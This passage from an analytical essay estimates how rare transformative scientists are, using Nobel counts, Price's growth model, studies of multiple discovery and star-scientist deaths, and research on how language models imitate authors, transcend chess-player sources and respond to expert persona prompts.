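Nobel laureates are the easiest group to count. The Nobel Prize website's pages *All Nobel Prizes in Physics*, *All Nobel Prizes in Chemistry* and *All Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine* list 229, 198 and 232 people up to 2025, or 658 different people, since Marie Curie won in both physics and chemistry. Laboratory News' *Nobel Prizes 2026 science winners named* (2026) adds six, bringing the total to 664. These prizes leave out mathematics, computer science and geology, and nobody who died before 1901 could win one.

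In *Human accomplishment*, the political scientist Charles Murray (2003) measured the eminence of people from 800 BC to 1950 by how often and how fully international reference works mention them. His inventory includes 4,002 people, according to a review in The American Conservative. Most were artists, writers, composers or philosophers, and about 1,400 worked in science, mathematics, medicine or technology.

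A list of people who founded or rebuilt a field is far shorter, and who belongs on it is a matter of taste. One version has ten names: Newton, Lavoisier, Darwin, Pasteur, Mendel, Maxwell, Einstein, von Neumann, Turing and Shannon. A stricter version might include only Newton, Darwin and Einstein.

### How many scientists there have been

Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, start from UNESCO's figure of 7.8 million researchers in 2013, about 0.1 percent of the world's population. The figure is in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. Ayan and colleagues add that it relies on employers' reports from the G20 countries, although universities in more than 160 countries grant doctorates. According to UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science*, the number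 of scientists grew by 13.7 percent from 2014 to 2018, which brings the total to about 9 million. The 15 million people who published between 1996 and 2011 outnumber this total mainly because so many of them wrote a paper or two and left research.

The total for all of history is not as large as one might expect. Price argued in the early 1960s that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. If the number of people entering science doubles every T years, the share of all entrants who started within the last L years is

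1 − 2^(−L/T).

Price thought the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years. Three doublings take 45 years, so at any given time, seven-eighths (87.5 percent) of all scientists up to then had started within the previous 45 years. The formula doesn't depend on the date, so the same was true in 1800 and will stay true as long as the growth continues. Price knew the growth couldn't continue forever. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History, he warned that at the old rate there would eventually be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog.

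In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Eric Gastfriend checked the title's claim against the number of PhDs granted in five countries since 1900. He found that the doubling time had lengthened only slightly, to about 18 years. Assuming that people receive a PhD at 27 and die at 80, he calculated that 90 percent of all PhD recipients were still alive. He had to extrapolate most of the early figures outside the United States, but the formula for steady exponential growth gives nearly the same answer, 87 percent.

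Applying the same growth rate to the 15 million authors gives an estimate of how many people have ever published. With a doubling time of 18 years, about 46 percent of everyone who had published by 2011 started in the last 16 years. The total in 2011 was therefore 33 million if all the earlier authors had stopped before 1996, or 15 million if all of them were still publishing. Continuing the growth to 2026 gives between 27 and 59 million people, and 40 million is a reasonable round figure.

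### The resulting rarities

| Group | Among researchers employed in 2018 (9 million) | Among authors, 1996–2011 (15 million) | Among all authors in history (40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray's scientists (about 1,400) | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Nobel laureates (664) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Ten founders | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 4 million |
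| Newton, Darwin and Einstein | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 13 million |

The estimate depends most by far on who counts as transformative. Narrowing that group from Murray's list to the three names makes such scientists more than 400 times as rare, while counting all authors in history instead of only employed researchers changes the estimate by a factor of about four.

The first two columns make great scientists look too common because they count the great scientists of a century or more but only the people working in a much shorter period. The dates don't match in the last column either, because Murray's inventory stops at 1950, when only about 5 percent of the 40 million had started their careers. Dividing his 1,400 scientists by those 2 million people gives one in about 1,500, which is 20 times the rate in the last column.

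### Why the fraction could mislead

The number of Nobel laureates can't grow in step with the number of scientists. *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Physics* quotes the rule that no prize may go to more than three people, so the three science prizes can have at most nine laureates a year. If the number of scientists doubles every 18 years and the number of laureates stays the same, a newcomer's chance of winning falls about 47-fold in a century, though ability has presumably not become that much rarer.

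The prizes also come late, typically about 20 years after the discovery, according to CERN's *Nobel Prize in Physics*, and some discoverers die first. With the number of scientists doubling every 18 years, more than half of all scientists in history started within the last 20 years, so few of them have had time to win. Excluding these recent scientists raises the rate from one in 60,000 to about one in 28,000.

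The list of founders shows an even stronger effect of time. By 1948, all ten had done the work that put them on the list. That is about one founder for every 200,000 people who had started in science by 1950, and none among the 38 million who have started since. At the earlier rate, those 38 million would have included another 190 founders. A different list would include some later names, but is unlikely to include 190.

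Early scientists may have had easier discoveries available. Gastfriend accepts that breakthroughs have become much harder for an individual, but argues that each advance now helps far more people and that new tools make further advances possible. According to ArtsJournal's *Measuring The Origins Of Ideas*, Murray found that Europe's rate of great achievement, adjusted for population, seemed to fall sharply from the mid-19th century, even though peace, wealth and political freedom were increasing.

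The way scientists become famous could produce the same pattern. A textbook has room for only so many names, and its author probably learned most of them from earlier textbooks. A discovery by a team of 50 is also less likely to make one person famous than a solo discovery. Both effects would make recent scientists look less exceptional than they are. How much of the decline they explain is unclear, but the difficulty of new discoveries matters more for an AI system. A system that starts work now can't discover gravity, so the lower modern rate is probably a better guide to what it would need than the rate in Newton's time.

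### Lost Einsteins

Lists of great scientists include only people who had the chance to do science. Women make up 2 percent of Murray's 4,002 people, according to The American Conservative. ArtsJournal reports that 72 percent of his significant figures between 1400 and 1950 came from Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Some of this imbalance reflects which people the reference works cover, but most women and most people outside a few countries had almost no access to a scientific education.

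In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked US patent records to tax records to trace 1.2 million inventors and, for the younger ones, their parents' incomes. Children of parents in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents who earned less than the median.

Bell and colleagues used school records from New York City to test whether the gap arose only because rich children were better at the relevant subjects. They compared children with similar mathematics scores at about age eight and found that the scores explained less than a third of the gap. Children with high scores were much more likely than others to become inventors, but mainly if their families were well off.

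Growing up near inventors seemed to matter a lot. Children from areas with many inventors in one technology tended to invent in that technology, and girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors were women. General ability or good schools would not easily explain such specific effects. Bell and colleagues used the term "lost Einsteins" for people who could have become inventors but didn't, and calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from high-income families.

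The name overstates what the data show, because the study counts anyone named on a patent or an application as an inventor, and most patents are minor. But the income gap was similar among inventors with highly cited patents, so the missing inventors probably include some very good ones.

A fourfold increase would make potential great scientists four times as common in the population, which is a small change compared with the differences between the rows of the table. It might not change how rare they are among researchers, because the new recruits would also increase the total number of researchers. A human-like prior can learn only from work that people did, so its training data doesn't include the discoveries that lost Einsteins would have made.

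### How far the best exceed the excellent

A one-in-ten-million scientist could be a hundred times as good as a one-in-a-thousand scientist, or only twice as good. If the gap is small, a system could imitate the more common one-in-a-thousand scientists and lose little.

How rare the most transformative scientists are depends on the shape of the tail. In the fitted Q model, a one-in-a-thousand scientist would be 3.1 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, and the best of 40 million would be about 5.4 above it. The best would get about three times as many citations as the one-in-a-thousand scientist from the same project, or five or six times as many with the wider differences between scientists that Janosov and colleagues estimated. But if the share of scientists with a Q above x fell as 1/x², the best would get 200 times as many. A sample of a few thousand physicists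 is too small to tell which curve holds at one in 40 million.

People who believe in a large gap often cite Einstein's work in 1905. While working full-time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a liquid) and introduced special relativity. Suppose 1,000 equally able physicists were working on all three problems. The chance that whoever solved the first would also solve the other two is one in a million, so luck is a very poor explanation. But if ten outstanding physicists were the only serious contenders, the chance rises to one in a hundred. Einstein's record is therefore strong evidence that he was far better than a typical physicist, but much weaker evidence that he was far better than the next nine.

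A heavy tail puts the best person far above the middle, but usually not far above the second best. Under the 1/x² curve, the best person is more than ten times as good as the second best only one time in a hundred, and less than 1.42 times as good half the time. Sceptics argue that if ability had such a heavy tail, somebody in history should have towered over even Einstein and von Neumann, but the absence of such a person is weaker evidence than it sounds.

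Differences in researchers' pay could be far larger than differences in their ability, according to *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The paper estimates that AI postdocs earn around $50,000 a year and the most sought-after researchers at leading companies more than $30 million, a ratio of about 600. It applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay if one person's work can reach a large market and a larger number of less able people are a poor substitute for the best one.

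Both conditions seem to hold at the leading AI companies. Suppose an ordinary researcher's improvement to a product is worth 10 cents a year to each of a billion users, and a researcher who is twice as good makes one worth 20 cents. The better researcher adds $100 million a year more than the ordinary one, and competing companies could bid their salary up towards that amount. Companies can't hire two ordinary researchers instead, because they have a limited number of chips for experiments and need people who know which experiments to run.

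Epoch AI illustrates this with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much because they all find the same two. The conclusion depends on that overlap. If each found a random two of the ten, five of them working independently would find 67 percent of the insights on average, more than twice as many as the superstar. For a system that draws many attempts from a human-like prior, the variety of the attempts could therefore matter as much as their average quality.

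Epoch AI's argument shows that high pay is weak evidence of a large gap in ability, but not that the gap is small. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality. Existing tests such as RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, use small, isolated tasks, while real projects involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination. According to Epoch AI, simulating a top researcher with AI would speed up research much more than simulating an average one if the best were 100 times as good, but not if their pay mostly reflects the market.

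### Rare among whom

The same scientist can be one in billions or one in a thousand, depending on the comparison group. More than 100 billion people have ever lived, so about one in ten billion was one of the ten founders. Among the 40 million people who have published research, the figure is one in 4 million.

Only a small fraction of researchers are experts on any one problem. If the number of researchers has doubled every 18 years, there were about 100,000 in 1905, and perhaps 1,000 of them were physicists who could have worked on the problems that led to special relativity. By this estimate, Einstein was one in a thousand among those physicists.

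For a human-like prior, the smallest group may be the most relevant. Giving a language model a technical description of the problem may narrow the prior from people in general to something like the experts. If one expert in a thousand would find the answer, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a thousand instead of one in 4 million. The upper limit on its hidden harm then falls from 4 million times the ordinary level to a thousand times. But the ordinary level is now that of the experts, who may be able to do more damage than most people.

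A thousand experts may all fail to solve a problem, and many problems remain unsolved after decades of work. Narrowing the prior also requires that somebody has already posed the problem. Before Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, some telephone engineers and mathematicians knew parts of what he used, but there was no community of information theorists to imitate.

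## Whether major discoveries depended on the people who made them

An exceptional scientist can make a discovery that other researchers would soon have made. A prior over good researchers already contains such a discovery, so a system doesn't need to imitate the exceptional scientist to make it. The evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently, the citations in important papers, and what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies.

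### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor.

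Some entries have broader labels than others, and the broader the label, the more people seem to have made the same discovery. The two astronomers who predicted Neptune in 1846 were describing the same planet, but the five men with claims to inventing the steamboat built different boats.

Robert Merton, who described the Matthew effect, argued in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so only discoveries with a single discoverer need explaining. He explained, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that once one scientist publishes, the others working on the problem stop. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence, since nobody would hurry without rivals close to the same discovery.

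Unpublished work offers a cleaner test because it can't stop others from making the same discovery. Henry Cavendish left many of his electrical results unpublished, and others later found them independently. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the inverse-square law of electric force about 12 years after Cavendish's experiment, and Georg Ohm published the law of electrical resistance about 46 years after Cavendish had found it. Neither discovery depended on Cavendish, though other scientists took decades longer to find the law of resistance.

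The fact that several people made the same discovery independently also doesn't show that an ordinary researcher could have made it. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so either could have replaced the other, but neither was an ordinary researcher.

### What chance alone would produce

Simonton, the psychologist behind the equal-odds rule, replied that multiples can arise by chance, even if no discovery is inevitable. Price had already made a similar calculation, using the image of 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. If a possible discovery has μ independent finders on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it has exactly n:

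P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

With μ = 1, nobody reaches for 368 of the 1,000 apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, two men reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. The last three numbers are close to those in Merton's list of 264 multiples, which had 179 doubles, 51 triples and 17 quadruples. If discoveries work like the apples, those with one finder outnumber the multiples, and more than a third of possible discoveries have no finder.

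But Merton's view can produce the same pattern if somebody is certain to make each discovery and the number of other people who find it before they hear the news follows a Poisson distribution. The table shows both models fitted to Simonton's 1979 list of 579 multiples.

| Independent finders | Simonton's list | Chance model, 0.76 finders on average | Inevitable discovery, 0.53 extra finders on average |
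|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 442 | 439 |
| 3 | 104 | 112 | 116 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The two models fit almost equally well, although 47 percent of possible discoveries remain unmade in the first and none do in the second. Lists of multiples can't show which model is right because they leave out possible discoveries that had one finder or none.

Even when only one person made a discovery, others may have been close to making it. Suppose other researchers would have needed another five years on average, but they stop after one year because they hear of the first success. The chance that one of them succeeds during that year is 1 − e^(−1/5), or 18 percent. The other 82 percent of such discoveries would be recorded as one person's work.

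More recent evidence suggests that multiples depend on how much attention a problem gets. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed the literature in *How common is independent discovery?* and concluded that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for others. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses citation patterns to identify breakthroughs that played equivalent roles, and finds that breakthroughs come in multiples. This supports Merton indirectly, since papers can have similar effects on later citations without containing the same discovery.

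Merton was cautious about calling discoveries inevitable. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) points out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. The historical record would look the same whether two people out of 20 solved it or two out of 2,000. Sampling from a human-like prior over those researchers would produce the solution in about one attempt in ten in the first case and one in a thousand in the second.

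Merton also argued that geniuses are neither irreplaceable nor dispensable, because other scientists would eventually make the same discoveries, but it would take many of them. His example in *The Matthew Effect in Science* is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who had a part in at least 32 multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one scientist). It took 30 other people to contribute what Kelvin did. The number needed to replace him must be higher than 30, because this count includes only the people who succeeded.

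### Who builds on whom

Even if geniuses make the famous discoveries, they might need the work of thousands of average scientists. This idea is called the Ortega hypothesis, after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. The Spectator (1972) quotes him as writing that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre".

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea by looking at which earlier work physicists cited. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), they report that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work that later discoveries built on, and that even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. A later test of five highly cited sociology articles also found few references to average scholars.

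Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a far larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, using all the articles and conference papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, together with the papers these cited. In every field, highly cited papers cited earlier highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did. If Ortega were right, both groups would have relied equally on work of medium impact.

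This is good evidence about whom scientists cite, but weaker evidence about whose work they needed. Famous scientists get disproportionate credit (the Matthew effect), and average ones may contribute measurements, instruments or failed attempts that nobody cites. References copied from other papers weaken the evidence further. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found signs of such copying in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself, where the same errors passed from one paper to the next.

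Citations also can't show whether an important paper had a substitute. If a rival was six months behind and gave up, whoever published first got all the later citations. The Coles could be right that a small elite produced the foundations of physics, even if a different elite would have produced much the same foundations.

### When a star scientist dies

Sudden deaths come closer to an experiment, since they remove a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 elite American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They were in about the top 5 percent of their profession, judged by grants, citations, patents and honours. Azoulay and colleagues identified 5,267 of their coauthors at medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar coauthors of elite scientists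 who were still alive.

After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent relative to the matched group, with papers weighted by the citation rate of their journals. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5 percent. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output did not recover.

The effects in the regression add up to a loss of about 17 percent for coauthors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, and 6 percent for the others. (Azoulay and colleagues give 12.2 percent for the first group, which seems to be only the additional loss.) The loss was no larger for coauthors at the star's institution, or for those whose star had sat on a grant panel. Losing the star's ideas therefore seems to have hurt coauthors more than losing the star's influence, although the study can't rule out help that wasn't recorded in the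 data, such as speaking to a journal editor on a coauthor's behalf.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whole subfields instead of coauthors. Their sample was 452 star scientists who died while active, suddenly or after an illness. They used a search program to find papers on the same topics as each star's recent work, which gave 3,076 subfields. Azoulay and colleagues compared these with about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who had not died, and left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

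Former coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield after the star's death, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. These non-collaborators published about 38 percent more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent, but their output of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the new authors had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on literature from outside it.

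The two studies are compatible because they count different people, and losing a star can hurt the people who worked with them without reducing the field's total output. Coauthors wrote only about 11 percent of the papers in a typical subfield, so a 20.7 percent fall in their output reduces the total by 2.3 percent. Everyone else wrote the other 89 percent, so an 8.6 percent rise in their output adds 7.6 percent. The net gain is about 5.3 percent, close to the 5.2 percent that Azoulay and colleagues measured for everyone together, which is too small to distinguish confidently from zero.

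The reason outsiders had stayed away is uncertain. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Outsiders mostly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, which suggests they had been reluctant to compete with one.

These results only partly support the idea that scientists are replaceable. Half of the 452 stars were over 60 when they died, and had probably done most of their important work. The outsiders' papers may not have been the ones the star would have written, and the field totals don't subtract the papers lost when the star died. Scientists in the top 5 percent are also far more common than founders of a field, so we can learn little from these deaths about what physics would have lost if Einstein had died in 1904.

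### Special and general relativity

Special relativity came close to being a multiple discovery. In 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published equations relating the space and time measurements of observers in relative motion. In June 1905, the month Einstein submitted his paper, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré corrected Lorentz's equations and argued that the principle of relativity applied to all forces, including gravity.

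Historians disagree about how much of special relativity was left for Einstein to discover. In a 1953 history, E. T. Whittaker credited the theory mainly to Lorentz and Poincaré. Gerald Holton and others objected that both men kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and treated only time measured at rest in it as true time. Einstein removed this distinction and derived the equations from two simple principles. No one knows whether Poincaré would have taken this step, but the equations and most of the predictions already existed, and Einstein later wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

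Far fewer people were close to discovering general relativity. Einstein started in 1907 from the observation that someone in free fall feels no weight, and he needed eight years and the help of the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to reach a theory in which matter and energy curve space and time. Other physicists were working on gravity but took different approaches. The best rival theory, by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, did not predict that gravity bends light, so the eclipse observations of 1919 would have counted against it.

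The mathematician David Hilbert submitted a paper on the same equations five days before Einstein submitted his final version in November 1915. Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported in 1997 that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper lacked the final form of the equations. The physicist Friedwardt Winterberg replied that somebody had cut away part of a page. The dispute hardly affects whether Einstein was replaceable, because Hilbert had heard him lecture on the problem that summer and was working from his approach.

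We can only guess how long physics would have waited for relativity without Einstein. Leopold Infeld, who worked with him in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein agreed others would have found special relativity but doubted that anyone would yet have found the general theory. Richard Feynman and others later derived the equations of general relativity by treating gravity as a field like those of particle physics, and Stachel sketched an imaginary route from Newton's theory through later geometry. Both routes suggest a delay of decades rather than centuries, but the people who worked them out knew what answer they were looking for. Models trained only on text from before a discovery might eventually provide a fairer test.

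### Delay and researcher-years

How replaceable an exceptional person is affects when a discovery comes and how much work ordinary researchers need to do to make it without that person. Suppose each of N researchers has a small chance r of making a discovery in any year, independently of the others. The average wait is 1/(Nr) years and the average amount of work is 1/r researcher-years, however many people share it.

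If about 1,000 physicists could have worked on special relativity, and they would have needed five more years without Einstein, he saved about 5,000 researcher-years. If general relativity would have taken 30 more years, and the same group had doubled every 18 years, like science as a whole, he saved about 56,000. Both delays are guesses, but they show how a discovery that others could eventually have made might still have taken them thousands more researcher-years.

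Running many copies of the software at once can shorten the delay. If each copy did a year of an ordinary researcher's work, 5,000 copies might find special relativity in a year, provided their attempts varied as much as those of 5,000 physicists. General relativity would be harder to find this way, because over 30 years physicists would also have gained new mathematics, new experiments and each other's results. Copies that started from the knowledge of 1907 and worked separately would have none of these. If an ordinary researcher's chance r is zero, because some necessary step is beyond them, no number of copies is enough.

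## What a model learns from the mixed writing of many authors

The thousands of copies that might stand in for Einstein would all run the same model, which learned from the writing of millions of people. Such a model could imitate humans in two ways. It might blend everyone's habits at each step, so that every sentence comes from an average of all writers. Or it might infer from the text so far what kind of person is writing, and continue as that kind of person would. Researchers call this unobserved writer a latent author. The second kind of imitation is far more likely to produce a rare scientist's work.

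### Averages and latent authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one unnamed author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict each next statement and then had it write articles. About 31 percent of its articles fitted the first type of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent fitted only the third. If the network had averaged all the authors at every statement, only about one article in 1,000 would have fitted the first type (assuming the two sets were equally large and did not overlap).

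A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98 percent of the time from the network's internal state after five statements. Andreas describes a similar result with real text, from an earlier network that learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its internal units tracked whether a reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

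### Ten unusual steps

Suppose a discovery takes ten unusual moves in a row. One author in 10,000 makes the right move with probability 0.5 at each step, and everyone else makes it with probability 0.05. A model that picks an author at random and stays with that author completes the sequence with probability

0.0001 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.9999 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the exceptional author. A model that averages the authors afresh at each step makes the right move with probability 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.05 = 0.050045, so it completes the sequence with probability

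0.050045¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion.

The two models give identical probabilities for the first move, yet they differ by a factor of a million over the whole sequence.

A language model can get the same result without choosing an author at the start, by updating its estimate of who is writing as the text goes on. The exceptional author is ten times as likely as anyone else to make a right move, so each right move multiplies by ten the odds that she is writing.

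| Right moves so far | Chance that the author is exceptional | Chance that the next move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 3 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 4 | 50 percent | 28 percent |
| 5 | 91 percent | 46 percent |
| 6 | 99 percent | 50 percent |

Most of the difficulty is in the first four moves, before the model has much reason to think that anyone unusual is writing. A prompt containing those moves would raise the chance of completing the other six to one in 128, but its writer would have to know the first four already. Other evidence about the author, such as her earlier papers, could help without giving away part of the answer. If that evidence removed all doubt that she was unusual, the model would complete all ten moves about once in 1,000 attempts.

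This assumes the model has learned to tell the exceptional author from the others, which training encourages only weakly. Training minimizes the average negative log probability of the text, and recognizing her would reduce that average by at most 0.04 percent in this example. A real model might therefore imitate common kinds of author accurately but treat the rarest as noise.

### Whose writing counts most

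The example also gives every author the same weight, but prolific authors take up more of the training text. Scientists who published every year from 1996 to 2011 averaged 25 times as many papers as the rest.

Training can also give extra weight to documents that have been copied many times. Developers usually remove duplicates, but some then use the number of copies as a sign of quality. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a rule under which a web page with two to five copies counts three times in training, and one with more than 1,000 copies counts ten times. Documents from other sources, including papers, count twice if they appear more than once.

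Curation also affects the mix. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports that academic PDFs made up about 11 percent of the text its developers collected but 13.6 percent of the text they used. The choice of websites can be even more uneven. In OpenWebText, a widely used training set, 1 percent of the web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, according to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022).

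If the exceptional author in the example wrote 25 times as much as each of the others, and the developers double-counted only her papers, she would supply about 0.5 percent of the text instead of 0.01 percent. The persistent model would then complete the sequence about once in 200,000 attempts. A perfectionist who published three papers would not gain a larger share of the text in this way.

Models also seem more likely to cite famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models. The references that existed had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields involved. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those chosen by human authors for the same papers. This is probably because a paper with 1,000 citations is mentioned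 in 1,000 other papers, and often in some textbooks too.

But most text about relativity comes from teachers, students and popularizers who already knew the theory when they wrote. A model can learn the theory very well from them and still learn little about how someone writes when they are about to discover it. Einstein's own papers are a tiny part of the total, and even they leave out much of the reasoning that led to them.

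### When imitation beats its sources

An imitator can still outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero.

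Temperature was essential because at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator chooses each move as often as its sources do on average, so its average result can't be better than that of the best source. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for when all the sources face the same situations and contribute equally. Lowering the temperature changes the result because it favours the most common move. Suppose that in some position the players choose the best move 40 percent of the time and each of six mistakes 10 percent of the time. The model plays the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 73 percent at 0.5, and practically always near zero.

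Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote, in which people's mistakes cancel out if they differ. In the games that Zhang and colleagues analysed, it raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions where a better move made a big difference.

Voting doesn't help against mistakes that most people share. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found that moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps, as this explanation predicts. That comparison covers only three datasets and only common positions, mostly near the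 start or end of a game.

Cancelling errors could help a lot in research made up of ordinary steps. If typical researchers get each of Shockley's eight steps right two-thirds of the time, as in the earlier example, a model of them at a temperature near zero would finish every paper without having to rank attempts.

But the same vote also removes a good move that almost nobody makes. In the ten-step example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of the right first move from 5 percent to 0.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

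Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, a model at zero temperature answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The 20 or so experts who knew a fact agreed with each other, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

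Specialization can also make a model more accurate than the experts it learns from, even if their errors aren't independent. With enough experts who each knew 1 percent of the facts, the model became almost perfect, provided they wrote mostly about what they knew. Scientists largely do this, since chemists write most of the chemistry papers. Training on their papers gives a model broader knowledge than any one scientist has, but somebody must already know each answer.

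In the hardest test, the model had to state facts that no single expert knew. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, and the model had to name the birthplace of the company's founder. It got 34 percent of such questions right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60 percent when Abreu and colleagues had it write out the intermediate fact first. Of their tests, this one is closest to the unusual combinations behind many high-impact papers. But the questions already specified which two facts to combine, and choosing what to combine is a large part of a scientist's work. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

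### Asking for an expert

Telling a model to write as an expert, with a persona prompt such as "You are a world-class physicist", mostly doesn't help on questions with known answers. We would expect it to help if a model can follow different kinds of author.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, with 25 attempts at each. No expert persona reliably raised any model's score on the science questions. On the other set, expert personas significantly helped only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Asking a model to answer as a layperson or a small child often lowered its score.

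Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested expert personas on nine models and 27 tasks and got somewhat better results. The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But adding an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. So a change in accuracy after a persona prompt may have nothing to do with expertise.

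Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even a short expert persona cut accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 71.6 to 68.0 percent, though personas improved scores for writing and extracting information. In models trained to reason at length, every persona improved reasoning, coding and science answers, whether or not its expertise matched the question. The extra text in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the persona it described.

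Assigning a role produces larger gains in open-ended work. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' answers to real requests in which users had assigned a role, with and without that role. The role raised scores for expert depth by 8 to 20 points in six of the models, but hardly changed them in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. It also lowered compliance with explicit instructions, such as a word limit, by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. A language model scored the answers for depth, and it may have given higher scores to answers that sounded like an expert's.

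The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) cites a study in which prompts such as "act as a scientist" significantly raised models' originality scores on psychological tests of creativity. These tests reward unusual answers, but in research an unusual answer also has to be right.

Lennart Meincke, who worked on the study of six models, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would really help, but that they matter less today. One plausible reason is that developers now train chatbots to give their best answer by default, so asking for an expert adds little, while asking for a toddler can still make the answer worse. A model trained only to predict text might gain more from imitating the right author. None of these tests asked for a discovery, so they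 are weak evidence about how a model would do if it imitated a great scientist on an unsolved problem.

### Recognizing an author and matching their ability

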